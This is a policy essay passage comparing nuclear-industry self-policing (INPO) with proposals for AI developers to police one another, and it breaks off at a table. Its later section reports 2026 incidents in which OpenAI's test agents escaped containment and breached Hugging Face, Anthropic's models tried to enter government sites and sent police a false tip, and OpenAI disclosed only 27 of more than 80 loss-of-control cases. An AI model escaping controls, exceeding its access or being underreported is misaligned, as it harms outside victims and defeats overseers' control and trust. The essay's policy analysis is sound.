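Unlike FirstEnergy, many of the new reactor companies neither belong to INPO nor have an expensive plant to protect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme for advanced reactors, aiming to have some running by 4 July 2026. According to the trade magazine POWER, the order also put certain test reactors under the department's authority, provided they sell no commercial power. Their builders can therefore start them without an NRC licence.

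Camacho asked the nine companies then in the programme about INPO. (By another count, in POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026), the department had chosen ten.) In April 2026 they stood as follows:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| In INPO's programme for suppliers | Natura Resources |
| Hoped to join that programme, perhaps in 2026 | Oklo |
| Called joining possible but made no commitment | Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy |
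| Replied without saying whether they would join | Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy |
| Did not reply | Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics |

Even Natura was only a supplier participant. INPO's operating members run plants, and they agree to implement its standards, according to INPO's *New Nuclear*.

The pilot companies are not typical of the field. INPO had eleven reactor vendors in its supplier programme, including newcomers such as NuScale and X-energy, and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Jeff Place, who runs INPO's industry strategy, told Camacho that these and five others in early talks made up most of the leading companies. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview from that January, he had said that INPO had hardly spoken to some vendors, many of which make microreactors, the smallest kind of reactor.

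On 21 July 2026, TerraPower announced that it had become the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full member (Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026)). It was not in the pilot programme. TerraPower will sell power to the public from its 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, which has an NRC construction permit but still needs an operating licence. The company expects to complete the reactor in 2030 (TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026)).

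Other reactors have started much sooner. In November 2026 the president of the American Nuclear Society wrote that five designs had achieved a sustained chain reaction since June (POWER, *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy*, 2026). The department has replaced the pilot programme with a larger one, which took in 13 more projects from 12 companies in a single round (POWER, *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*).

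### Why a newcomer might join or stay out

Place appeals to shared fate, telling ANS that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, "creates challenges for the entire industry". He also argues that INPO saves its members money, because a large plant spends about $10 million recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown. INPO can also help with training, which utilities used to handle but developers must now arrange if they plan to run their own reactors. Insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

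Aalo's adviser Jimmy Glotfelty replied that it was too early to commit. The company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and it thought that adapting INPO's model to small reactors needed care. Meanwhile, it would use INPO's published practices. That may be sensible, but a company that only reads INPO's advice has no inspectors to point out when it isn't following that advice. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced its benefits.

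The objection about size has some merit. INPO developed around large conventional plants, as Place concedes. Suppose that dues and inspections cost an owner $1 million a year. The owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time would pay 13 cents per megawatt-hour. TerraPower would pay 37 cents, but the owner of a single 10-megawatt reactor would pay almost $13. At a price of $100 a megawatt-hour, the small reactor would earn less than $8 million a year, so Place's $10 million shutdown cannot be used to estimate what INPO would save its owner. A company with fifty identical microreactors could spread the cost, but only if INPO inspected them as a fleet.

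A start-up with $300 million of assets can lose at most $300 million in an accident, but the same accident might cost the incumbents $5 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point therefore reduces the start-up's expected loss by $3 million and the incumbents' by $50 million. If the precaution costs $10 million, the start-up will not pay for it, but the incumbents should be willing to, provided the start-up gives them access.

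Newcomers have a good deal to fear from one another's accidents. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, companies that were still building reactors lost more than comparable owners of finished ones. A start-up's whole value may rest on permission to build, which another start-up's accident could delay for years. Its investors may give up before then, whereas a utility could keep selling power from its existing plants. A start-up therefore has reason to want careful rivals, but it can leave the policing to someone else.

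### What incumbents can do about an outsider

INPO cannot inspect a company that has not joined, and its president cannot embarrass an executive who does not attend its meetings. INPO could punish an outsider by withholding its reports on mishaps, but that company would then be more likely to repeat them. The Price-Anderson Act also gives the incumbents little leverage, because its retrospective premium applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. The owner of a microreactor and the other companies therefore do not pay for each other's accidents.

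Incumbents can make membership cheaper and more useful for newcomers. INPO has invited newcomers to join a committee that advises it on how to support them. It could also offer small companies shorter inspections for lower dues, but a company might then join for the name and learn little. The example suggests that incumbents could afford to subsidise full inspections instead.

They could also put pressure on a start-up through the companies it depends on. A data-centre owner buying its power, an insurer or a lender could insist on INPO membership. The utilities planned to use their new mutual insurer this way in 1979. But incumbents now compete with some of the newcomers for customers, and they might face an antitrust suit if they organised a boycott of a company outside INPO.

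Some utilities may prefer to distance themselves from the start-ups. If a test reactor failed, a utility could tell the public that the NRC had licensed its own reactors but not the one that failed. This might work with investors, who distinguished among utilities after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. But Chernobyl also suggests that a difference in design does not fully protect other owners.

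The NRC has the most power to bring new reactor companies into INPO, at least once they want to sell electricity. INPO accreditation is the only independent way to meet the NRC's training requirements that the agency recognises, so a company without it would have to satisfy the NRC directly. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than his agency's. Yet the NRC is reducing its own routine inspections, by 40 per cent according to POWER. Nieh has defended inspection cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture, but that defence hardly applies to companies that have never run a reactor and do not belong to INPO.

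## The argument that AI developers share a fate, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, resemble the reactor start-ups more than the utilities of 1979. Most are young, they compete hard, and no common body inspects them. Writers who want AI developers to police one another have nevertheless used those utilities as their model.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early paper in this literature, cited INPO and Responsible Care as examples of industry self-regulation. It followed King and Lenox in suggesting that the NRC's backing may explain why INPO did better.

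Comparisons with nuclear technology have since multiplied. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most of its categories concern nuclear weapons, the Cold War or international treaties. Only one covers domestic safety regulation, the category that fits the comparison with reactor owners. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, changes quickly and is hard to detect from outside. Hatz replies that such differences can be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the utilities, but it isn't evidence that AI developers would behave like them.

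### Trout's argument

Trout gave the fullest version of the argument in December 2025. He starts from the reputation commons, which lets a careless firm benefit from the good reputation of careful ones. He doesn't think this matters much for everyday faults in AI. Users can check how often a chatbot makes things up, and business customers, who find the products harder to judge, can now buy insurance against some failures.

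He worries about a rare disaster, which he calls an "AI Three Mile Island". None had happened when he wrote, so he argues from other industries, chiefly nuclear power. He expects an AI disaster to get enormous press coverage, and the public already distrusts the technology. In the extreme case, the industry would shrink or collapse, and people would lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

This creates a free-rider problem. Suppose a developer saves $200 million a year by testing its models less, which raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost the developer and each of its four rivals $10 billion. The developer's average yearly loss rises by $100 million, which is less than it saves, but the five companies' combined average loss rises by $500 million.

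The argument switches mechanisms halfway through, from shared reputation to regulation. Everyday faults damage a shared reputation because buyers cannot tell one firm from another. But after Three Mile Island, everyone knew which company had failed, and the NRC still imposed new requirements on the others. Whether AI developers share a fate in a disaster therefore depends mostly on what governments would do, and much less on how well customers understand the models.

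Trout also cites the lawsuit between General Public Utilities and Babcock & Wilcox as an example of the utilities policing one another. Relying on a *Washington Post* opinion article from February 1983, he writes that the two companies settled under pressure from other reactor owners. If so, AI developers with the same fear of publicity might press one another to keep quiet about near misses.

The second problem Trout raises would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. When several well-meaning parties can each take a harmful step alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to take it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who believes he has made a superhuman AI safe, ignores the few outsiders who know what he is doing, and releases it.

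Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of honestly misjudging a dangerous model as safe, and that their errors are independent. If n developers can each release such a model, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 5 per cent with one developer, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten. If a release needed the approval of three developers out of five, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. In practice, developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they would often be wrong together. Adding developers would then raise the chance less than the formula implies, and requiring three approvals would lower it less.

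The curse has little to do with shared fate. A founder who is sure that his model is safe expects no disaster, so it doesn't matter to him that one would ruin his rivals too. He might change his mind if other developers showed him evidence he lacked, or if somebody had the power to stop him.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout would give an insurer that power. His proposal would legally require the few leading developers to each carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. Insurers could not exclude these risks, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, which is an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. Trout thinks Google and Microsoft would otherwise use captives.

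After talking with insurers, he expects ordinary insurance companies to refuse cover much above $500 million. Developers would still have to be insured, so the government would encourage them to form a mutual, as the nuclear utilities did, but would not require it. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators can force insurers to join. The developers would then pay higher premiums.

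A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, pay for safety research and make cover conditional on particular precautions. Its policyholders would elect its board. Trout considers this the closest practical thing to letting rivals vote on one another's behaviour, and so thinks it might remedy both the free riding and the unilateralist's curse.

But the members' shared loss would not give them much reason to police one another. If five developers owned the mutual and one of them made a claim for the full $2 billion, each would bear $400 million. Halving a 1 per cent yearly risk of such a claim would save each of the others an average of $2 million a year. Trout uses shared fate to justify his remedy, but the mutual would get most of its power from the law, because a developer that it refused to cover could not lawfully continue operating.

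Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell how risky one AI developer is compared with another. Trout concedes the difficulty but replies that insurers can still insist on specific precautions, as cyber insurers insist on multi-factor login, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage reckless expansion. But careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same premium, so it wouldn't show which ones were careless.

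Insurers can change behaviour when they know what to look for. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how American towns adopt model codes because insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces them and set prices accordingly. But as the title indicates, insurers have been withdrawing from AI, which makes Trout's threat of a forced pool more important to his plan.

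Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance and might gain from a law requiring such insurance. He discloses this and says the company did not pay for the research. He also argues against a broad mandate covering small, frequent accidents, which are closer to what such start-ups insure now.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes using the law to create a shared loss. All the leading developers would be jointly liable for any damage that a culpable developer could not pay for. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the idea from American state guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

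Suppose a developer causes $125 billion of damage, the figure Friedman gives for Hurricane Katrina, and can pay only $25 billion. Four other developers owe the remaining $100 billion. Friedman would divide it by how risky each company is, so suppose their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, which makes the smallest bill $10 billion. If inspecting the careless developer halved a 1 per cent yearly risk of such a disaster, it would save the company with the smallest share an average of $50 million a year. An inspectorate costing $20 million a year would be worth the money to any of the four, even if the other three paid nothing.

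Trout's doubts about collective liability rest on the retrospective premium of 1975, but the failure of a $5 million charge to make plant owners monitor one another is weak evidence about a charge 2,000 times as large. In a newsletter on AI insurance, aashishreddy wrongly credits the premium with "strong peer-monitoring incentives", but the owners did not start monitoring one another until after Three Mile Island.

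Friedman's scheme is meant to deal with companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause, but it would bill some of their rivals for more than they could pay. A developer with $5 billion of assets cannot pay $10 billion, so it would behave as though only $5 billion were at stake.

His measure of risk is also questionable. He suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in a developer's models, and revenue from AI. A company could lower its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more carefully.

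Friedman responds to the worry that a developer would take less care if it knew its rivals would pay. In the simplest form of the scheme, the rivals would pay only after the developer had spent everything it had. He adds that rivals who thought the developer had become more reckless would have more reason to press it to stop. That may be true, but the utilities had plenty of reason to press Philadelphia Electric, and for years it did not change.

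The scheme would compel developers to share the loss and leave them to decide how to prevent it. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account, Friedman (2025) suggests that they might form mutuals, as large law firms have done, or share the tools they develop for keeping a model's behaviour in line with what people intend. Such tools are cheap to copy and hard to profit from, so a developer has little commercial reason to invest in them. A developer that was liable for its rivals' disasters would want every rival to have these tools.

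### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It runs a fund for safety research and a programme for members to share information. It also has working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on the security of AI systems, and on developers' frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities.

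The Forum does some of what INPO did in circulating lessons from mishaps, but it has no inspectors like the teams INPO sent into plants, and it cannot fine members or stop them from releasing models. Trout thinks the Forum could be the "germ" of mutual policing but has a very long way to go.

Members have also cooperated against the copying of their models, including by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), many people suspected that the Chinese company Moonshot had made its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The cooperation shows that fierce rivals can share information when an outsider threatens them all. But copying costs each of them money directly, and they can act against it without criticising another member. Policing a careless member would be much harder, because the others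 would have to confront a fellow member of the Forum.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about such bodies. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and regard industry consortia as key to the safety gains in both. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in AI because the developers have the expertise and the money. The nuclear evidence is weaker than this implies, since INPO's effect on safety is hard to separate from the NRC's. Five of the paper's recommendations are for consortia such as the Forum, and two are for national regulators.

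*Beyond Training* (2026) is more pessimistic about governing AI at the point of use. Of the four scenarios it compares, it rates voluntary self-regulation the weakest. Of the twenty ratings for that scenario, twelve are merely "supporting", four are "irrelevant" and three are "blocks", meaning that self-regulation would obstruct the measure. No other scenario has a "blocks" rating. Self-regulation rates poorly because some measures need a trusted third party to confirm a company's claims, and companies that only regulate themselves do not have one.

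Self-regulation works best for keeping a model's written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. *Beyond Training* excludes consortia with independent auditors or accredited laboratories from its definition of self-regulation, but acknowledges that such consortia could do better.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body of that kind in July 2026. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kahn reports that the leading developers would pay for it, and that its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for safety and security, working with government laboratories where national security was involved.

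At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States.

The voluntary stage would put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that waited 30 days for its tests would give a month's lead to any that did not. Compulsory tests would remove this disadvantage by making every developer wait. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for a precise timetable for making them compulsory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

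Among Hassabis's rivals, Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that the administration was considering such a body, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. If developers support the plan because they fear stricter rules, they share an interest, much as the utilities did when Congress threatened to stop construction. But they could have that interest without believing that a rival's accident would hurt them.

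FINRA's record suggests that compulsion is not enough either. Critics accuse it of going easy on the firms that fund it. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in its first year with the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA complained that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. An AI standards body could have the same weakness, since a handful of companies would fund it.

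### Rivals for the same customers

Unlike the reactor owners of 1979, AI developers can take one another's customers, so a developer could gain more from a rival's disaster than it would lose from the backlash. A developer with a reputation for safety might gain the most, whereas utilities in good standing with regulators still lost, though less than the others.

Competition also distracts developers from the danger. RAND, a research organisation, studied security rules in seven American frameworks and concludes that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate in AI. Trout points out that many developers are start-ups running at enormous losses, whose managers probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he had held back on AI until he realised it would happen with or without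 him.

The objection is strongest when the victims are customers. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm other people. In one of his examples, a developer's coding agent brings down a client's systems. Other clients can protect themselves by switching to a rival, which then gains. In another, a model still in testing copies itself onto outside servers and commits serious crimes there. The victims were not the developer's customers, so they cannot protect themselves by switching. They would have to ask the government for help, and its response might restrict every developer. The comparison with reactor owners is therefore much better for this second kind of accident.

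Friedman's law firm example shows that competitors can insure one another. It gives less reason to expect this of competitors in a race, because no law firm expects to dominate its market by being first with a new product, whereas Friedman thinks AI developers plausibly could.

Trout argues that an insurer can resist competitive pressure because it has no stake in which of its policyholders wins. That is true of an outside insurer, but the members of a mutual elect its board, and they care a great deal about who wins. They might hold a rival to a strict standard because it was ahead of them, or be lenient with one another so that all of them could move faster. The forced pool, which Trout regards as second best, would at least avoid this conflict.

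### Foreign and open-weight developers

An arrangement among the leading American companies would leave out some of the developers they have most reason to worry about. Moonshot is Chinese, and according to Kahn its Kimi K3 almost equals the best American models. Other developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy. A model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it, so rivals would have to apply pressure before the developer published it.

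Governments could regulate some of these outsiders. If Hassabis's tests became compulsory, they would apply to any foreign company that wanted American users but not, as Kahn notes, to a model that another country built for its own military or government.

Control over computer chips might reach further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that training a frontier model takes huge and visible infrastructure, so regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some of the proposals Hatz reviews would therefore deny chips to countries that refuse to take part.

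This reply assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. Kimi K3 is a difficult case for it, because Moonshot nearly caught up even though Chinese developers have worse access to advanced chips. Observers suspected both distillation and the use of chips obtained despite American export controls, and either would mean that a company could get around the restriction. In any case, governments would have to enforce the restriction, so the reply does not show that developers could police an outsider themselves.

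The American companies could still suffer for what an outsider did. Italy gave up its reactors after an explosion in the Soviet Union, and the US government might similarly restrict its own AI developers after an AI disaster abroad.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Friedman thinks a genuine safety agreement would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove any doubt, he would write an exemption into the law that created the joint liability. Trout expects compulsory insurance to offer similar protection, because the developers would be cooperating with the government's approval.

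The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. They could easily defend exchanging reports on mishaps. They would find it harder to defend an agreement among four of them to cut off the fifth until it delayed its next model, because a court would have trouble telling whether they feared the model or the competition. Antitrust law is therefore a greater obstacle to the pressure that policing requires than to sharing advice.

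The utilities had a way around this problem. In Trout's reading of Rees, INPO got a plant owner's top executives removed by sharing damaging information with the NRC. An AI developer could also report a rival to the authorities without any agreement among competitors. But the United States has no AI regulator that could shut down a developer as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

### Rescue or backlash

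A government might also protect its AI developers after a disaster to stay ahead of other countries. Trout observes that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to national security and the economy. Developers that expect a bailout have less reason to be careful, and expecting favourable loans, government contracts or emergency services they never paid for would have a similar effect.

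But Trout recognises that this is in tension with his warning about an AI Three Mile Island. The more likely a disaster is to bring a regulatory backlash, the less likely it is to bring a rescue, so the two are "mutually exclusive to an extent".

Suppose a backlash would cost each innocent developer $10 billion. If a disaster has a 60 per cent chance of causing one, each developer's expected loss from a rival's disaster is $6 billion. If the government's wish to stay ahead of China cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to $2 billion, and policing is worth only a third as much. The careless developer would also have less to fear from its own disaster.

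The two can also happen together. In Japan, the government kept TEPCO in business and the other utilities had to contribute to the compensation while their own reactors were shut, so the rescue was part of their spillover loss. Friedman allows for something similar in AI, suggesting that rivals might have to pay before a culpable developer had exhausted its own money if, for example, the developer was close to a safety breakthrough or its assets might otherwise go to a less scrupulous owner. A careful developer could then have to pay to keep a careless competitor in business.

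## Who bore the consequences of the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well these agents could hack and had meant to keep them in a closed environment. In August, it acknowledged that the agents had reached the internet and entered other companies' systems.

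*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first announcement and a similar one from Anthropic came about a week apart. Both companies said their models had got into real computer systems without permission. Meta and Google later disclosed or confirmed breaches by their own models.

None of these incidents came close to the AI Three Mile Island that Trout worries about. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Still, officials and rival companies had to decide whom to hold responsible, and their choices are some evidence of whether AI developers share a fate. This evidence is weaker than that of 1979, because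 most of the leading developers had incidents of their own. The NRC made Duke Power shut its reactors even though Duke had not had an accident. If a regulator investigated Anthropic in October 2026, the reason may have been the conduct of Anthropic's own models.

The main official and legal consequences up to early December fell as follows:

| Consequence | Date in 2026 | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|
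| Hugging Face's demand for $100 million of computing | July | OpenAI |
| Demand for answers from a coalition of 15 states | August | OpenAI |
| Senate inquiry | September | OpenAI |
| California's investigation, then lawsuit | September and November | OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission's demands for documents | October | OpenAI and Anthropic, with others to follow |
| Two bills in Congress | Summer | Large developers, if the bills pass |
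| White House accord | September | Six companies, including Nvidia |

### The claims against OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward five days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he still asked for $100 million of computing power as compensation, and for full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July.

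Delangue did not ask OpenAI's rivals for anything. They would not have owed money even under Friedman's scheme, which makes other developers pay only when the one at fault cannot. OpenAI was then discussing a data-centre project in Ohio that might cost more than $500 billion, and a company of that size would need its rivals to cover the damage only after an enormous accident.

State officials also targeted only OpenAI at first. In August a coalition of 15 states, by City & State PA's (2026) count, demanded an explanation from the company. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday, who joined the coalition, argued that powerful AI systems without sufficient safeguards can do harm far beyond the companies that develop them (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and members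 of a Senate subcommittee sent questions about it to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest, opening an investigation in September and suing OpenAI on 16 November. He accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance, and alleges that it ignored warning signs. OpenAI has conceded part of this, acknowledging in its own report that it missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI's August technical report traces unexpected behaviour by its agents back to May.

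The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the article appeared.

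Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, they would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one, and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and a judge to order it to change how it operates, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

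OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers had found in their own work (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI, the company at fault, was objecting that an official had treated it differently from the others. In a reputation commons, one would instead expect the careful firms to object to being grouped with the careless one.

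Bonta had particular reasons to pick OpenAI, so his choice does not prove that officials will always distinguish among developers. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report, Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under an agreement that bound the company to security commitments. The newsletter adds that he was watching whether the wider industry obeyed state law. If he wins, his case could also hurt other developers, because a ruling that careless testing of AI agents is a public nuisance would help him sue any company that tested its agents in the same way.

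At least eight other states sued OpenAI in the autumn, but they accuse ChatGPT of harming children and giving dangerous advice. They would probably have sued even without the July break-in, so their suits are weak evidence of its consequences.

### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened a broader investigation that covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. It became public on 30 September (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). At first sight this is a clear spillover loss, because a regulator investigated a whole industry after one company's accident.

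The FTC investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). If so, the disclosure cannot have caused the investigation, although it may well have changed what the investigators looked for.

In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Anthropic's own incidents had given the FTC new reasons to investigate it that month. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites, and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

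More demands were to follow, but accounts differ on who would receive them. CBS News writes of third-party organisations and Engadget of third-party AI companies, though both rely on the same source. If the FTC questions developers that had no incident, they will pay legal costs because of their rivals' incidents. If it questions METR, a non-profit that examined several of the incidents, it will only be gathering evidence about the companies it already suspects. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, says the agency did plan to question METR's executives.

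### Bills, polls and the price of shares

New legislation would be a much better example of shared fate, because it would bind careful and careless developers alike. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes two bills that members of Congress introduced that summer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. The maximum fine is about $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the Hugging Face break-in and what he considered the weak safeguards on two of Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act would extend a framework already in California and New York law to the whole country and add an emergency power to shut models down. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and spending on AI.

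Even a developer that had never lost control of an agent would have to comply with both. But rules that two states already had before the break-in did not result from it, so the emergency shutdown is the main candidate for a consequence. The political response was also mild at first. When Altman visited Congress soon after the disclosure, a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings, and he answered "not really".

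By late September Congress was moving slowly because of the November elections, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of an American report. The White House had considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry and had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. By comparison, within seven months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Senate had voted for a limited ban on reactor construction.

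The public was uneasy about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, which CBS News cited in October, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A single poll cannot show how much of this unease the incidents caused, and people had other reasons for it. In April, for example, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show whether people thought worse of developers other than OpenAI.

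Share prices gave the earliest estimate of spillover losses among the utilities, but they are much less useful for the AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September, so there is no daily share price to use in an event study. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed, but investors value them largely for advertising and chips, and other news could easily hide any effect of the incidents. Around the time of the disclosure, for example, Nvidia's shares fell 5 per cent in a day on word that it might guarantee $250 billion of OpenAI's data-centre costs.

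The standard method would also understate a loss common to all AI companies. About 40 per cent of the American stock market is now tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If all those shares fell by 5 per cent and the rest stayed level, the market would fall by 2 per cent. An AI company with a beta of 1 would then show an abnormal loss of only 3 per cent, because the method would subtract the market's fall, which the AI shares themselves had caused.

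The incidents are also a poor test of rivalry gain. A business that left OpenAI because of its agents would have had to choose among companies whose agents had also misbehaved, and Anthropic made its announcement too soon to profit much from looking safer. OpenAI's customers also had no urgent reason to leave, since OpenAI said that the break-in had not affected their data or service. The people whose data the agents reached were customers of Hugging Face, so the accident harmed what Trout calls outsiders.

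### Pauses

The companies first responded by pausing some of their own work. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company said that one pause, on part of its training, was two weeks long. OpenAI and Anthropic also suspended some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

OpenAI nevertheless released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 44 days after it disclosed the break-in. Later that month it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around its controls on internet access. OpenAI paused because of its own incidents, whereas the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors kept them shut for weeks or months in 1979 because of another company's accident. If anything, OpenAI's pauses slightly helped its rivals, who could use the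 time to catch up.

Some developers may have slowed down because of incidents elsewhere. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He used the delay to argue that the industry did not need a common slowdown, since a company could hold back a model when it saw a problem. His position resembles that of a utility that satisfied regulators about its own record and left other owners to do the same, and it offers no protection against a rival that sees no problem.

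### Joint appeals

Many people inside the companies disagreed with Zuckerberg. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some at Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to back an international arrangement that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down on its own. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

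Axios compares AI developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for example, that two developers are each considering a six-month slowdown. Each developer that slows down reduces the expected cost of an accident by $3 billion for both. Slowing down costs a developer $4 billion in lost business if its rival also slows down, and $8 billion if the rival does not.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
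|---|---|---|
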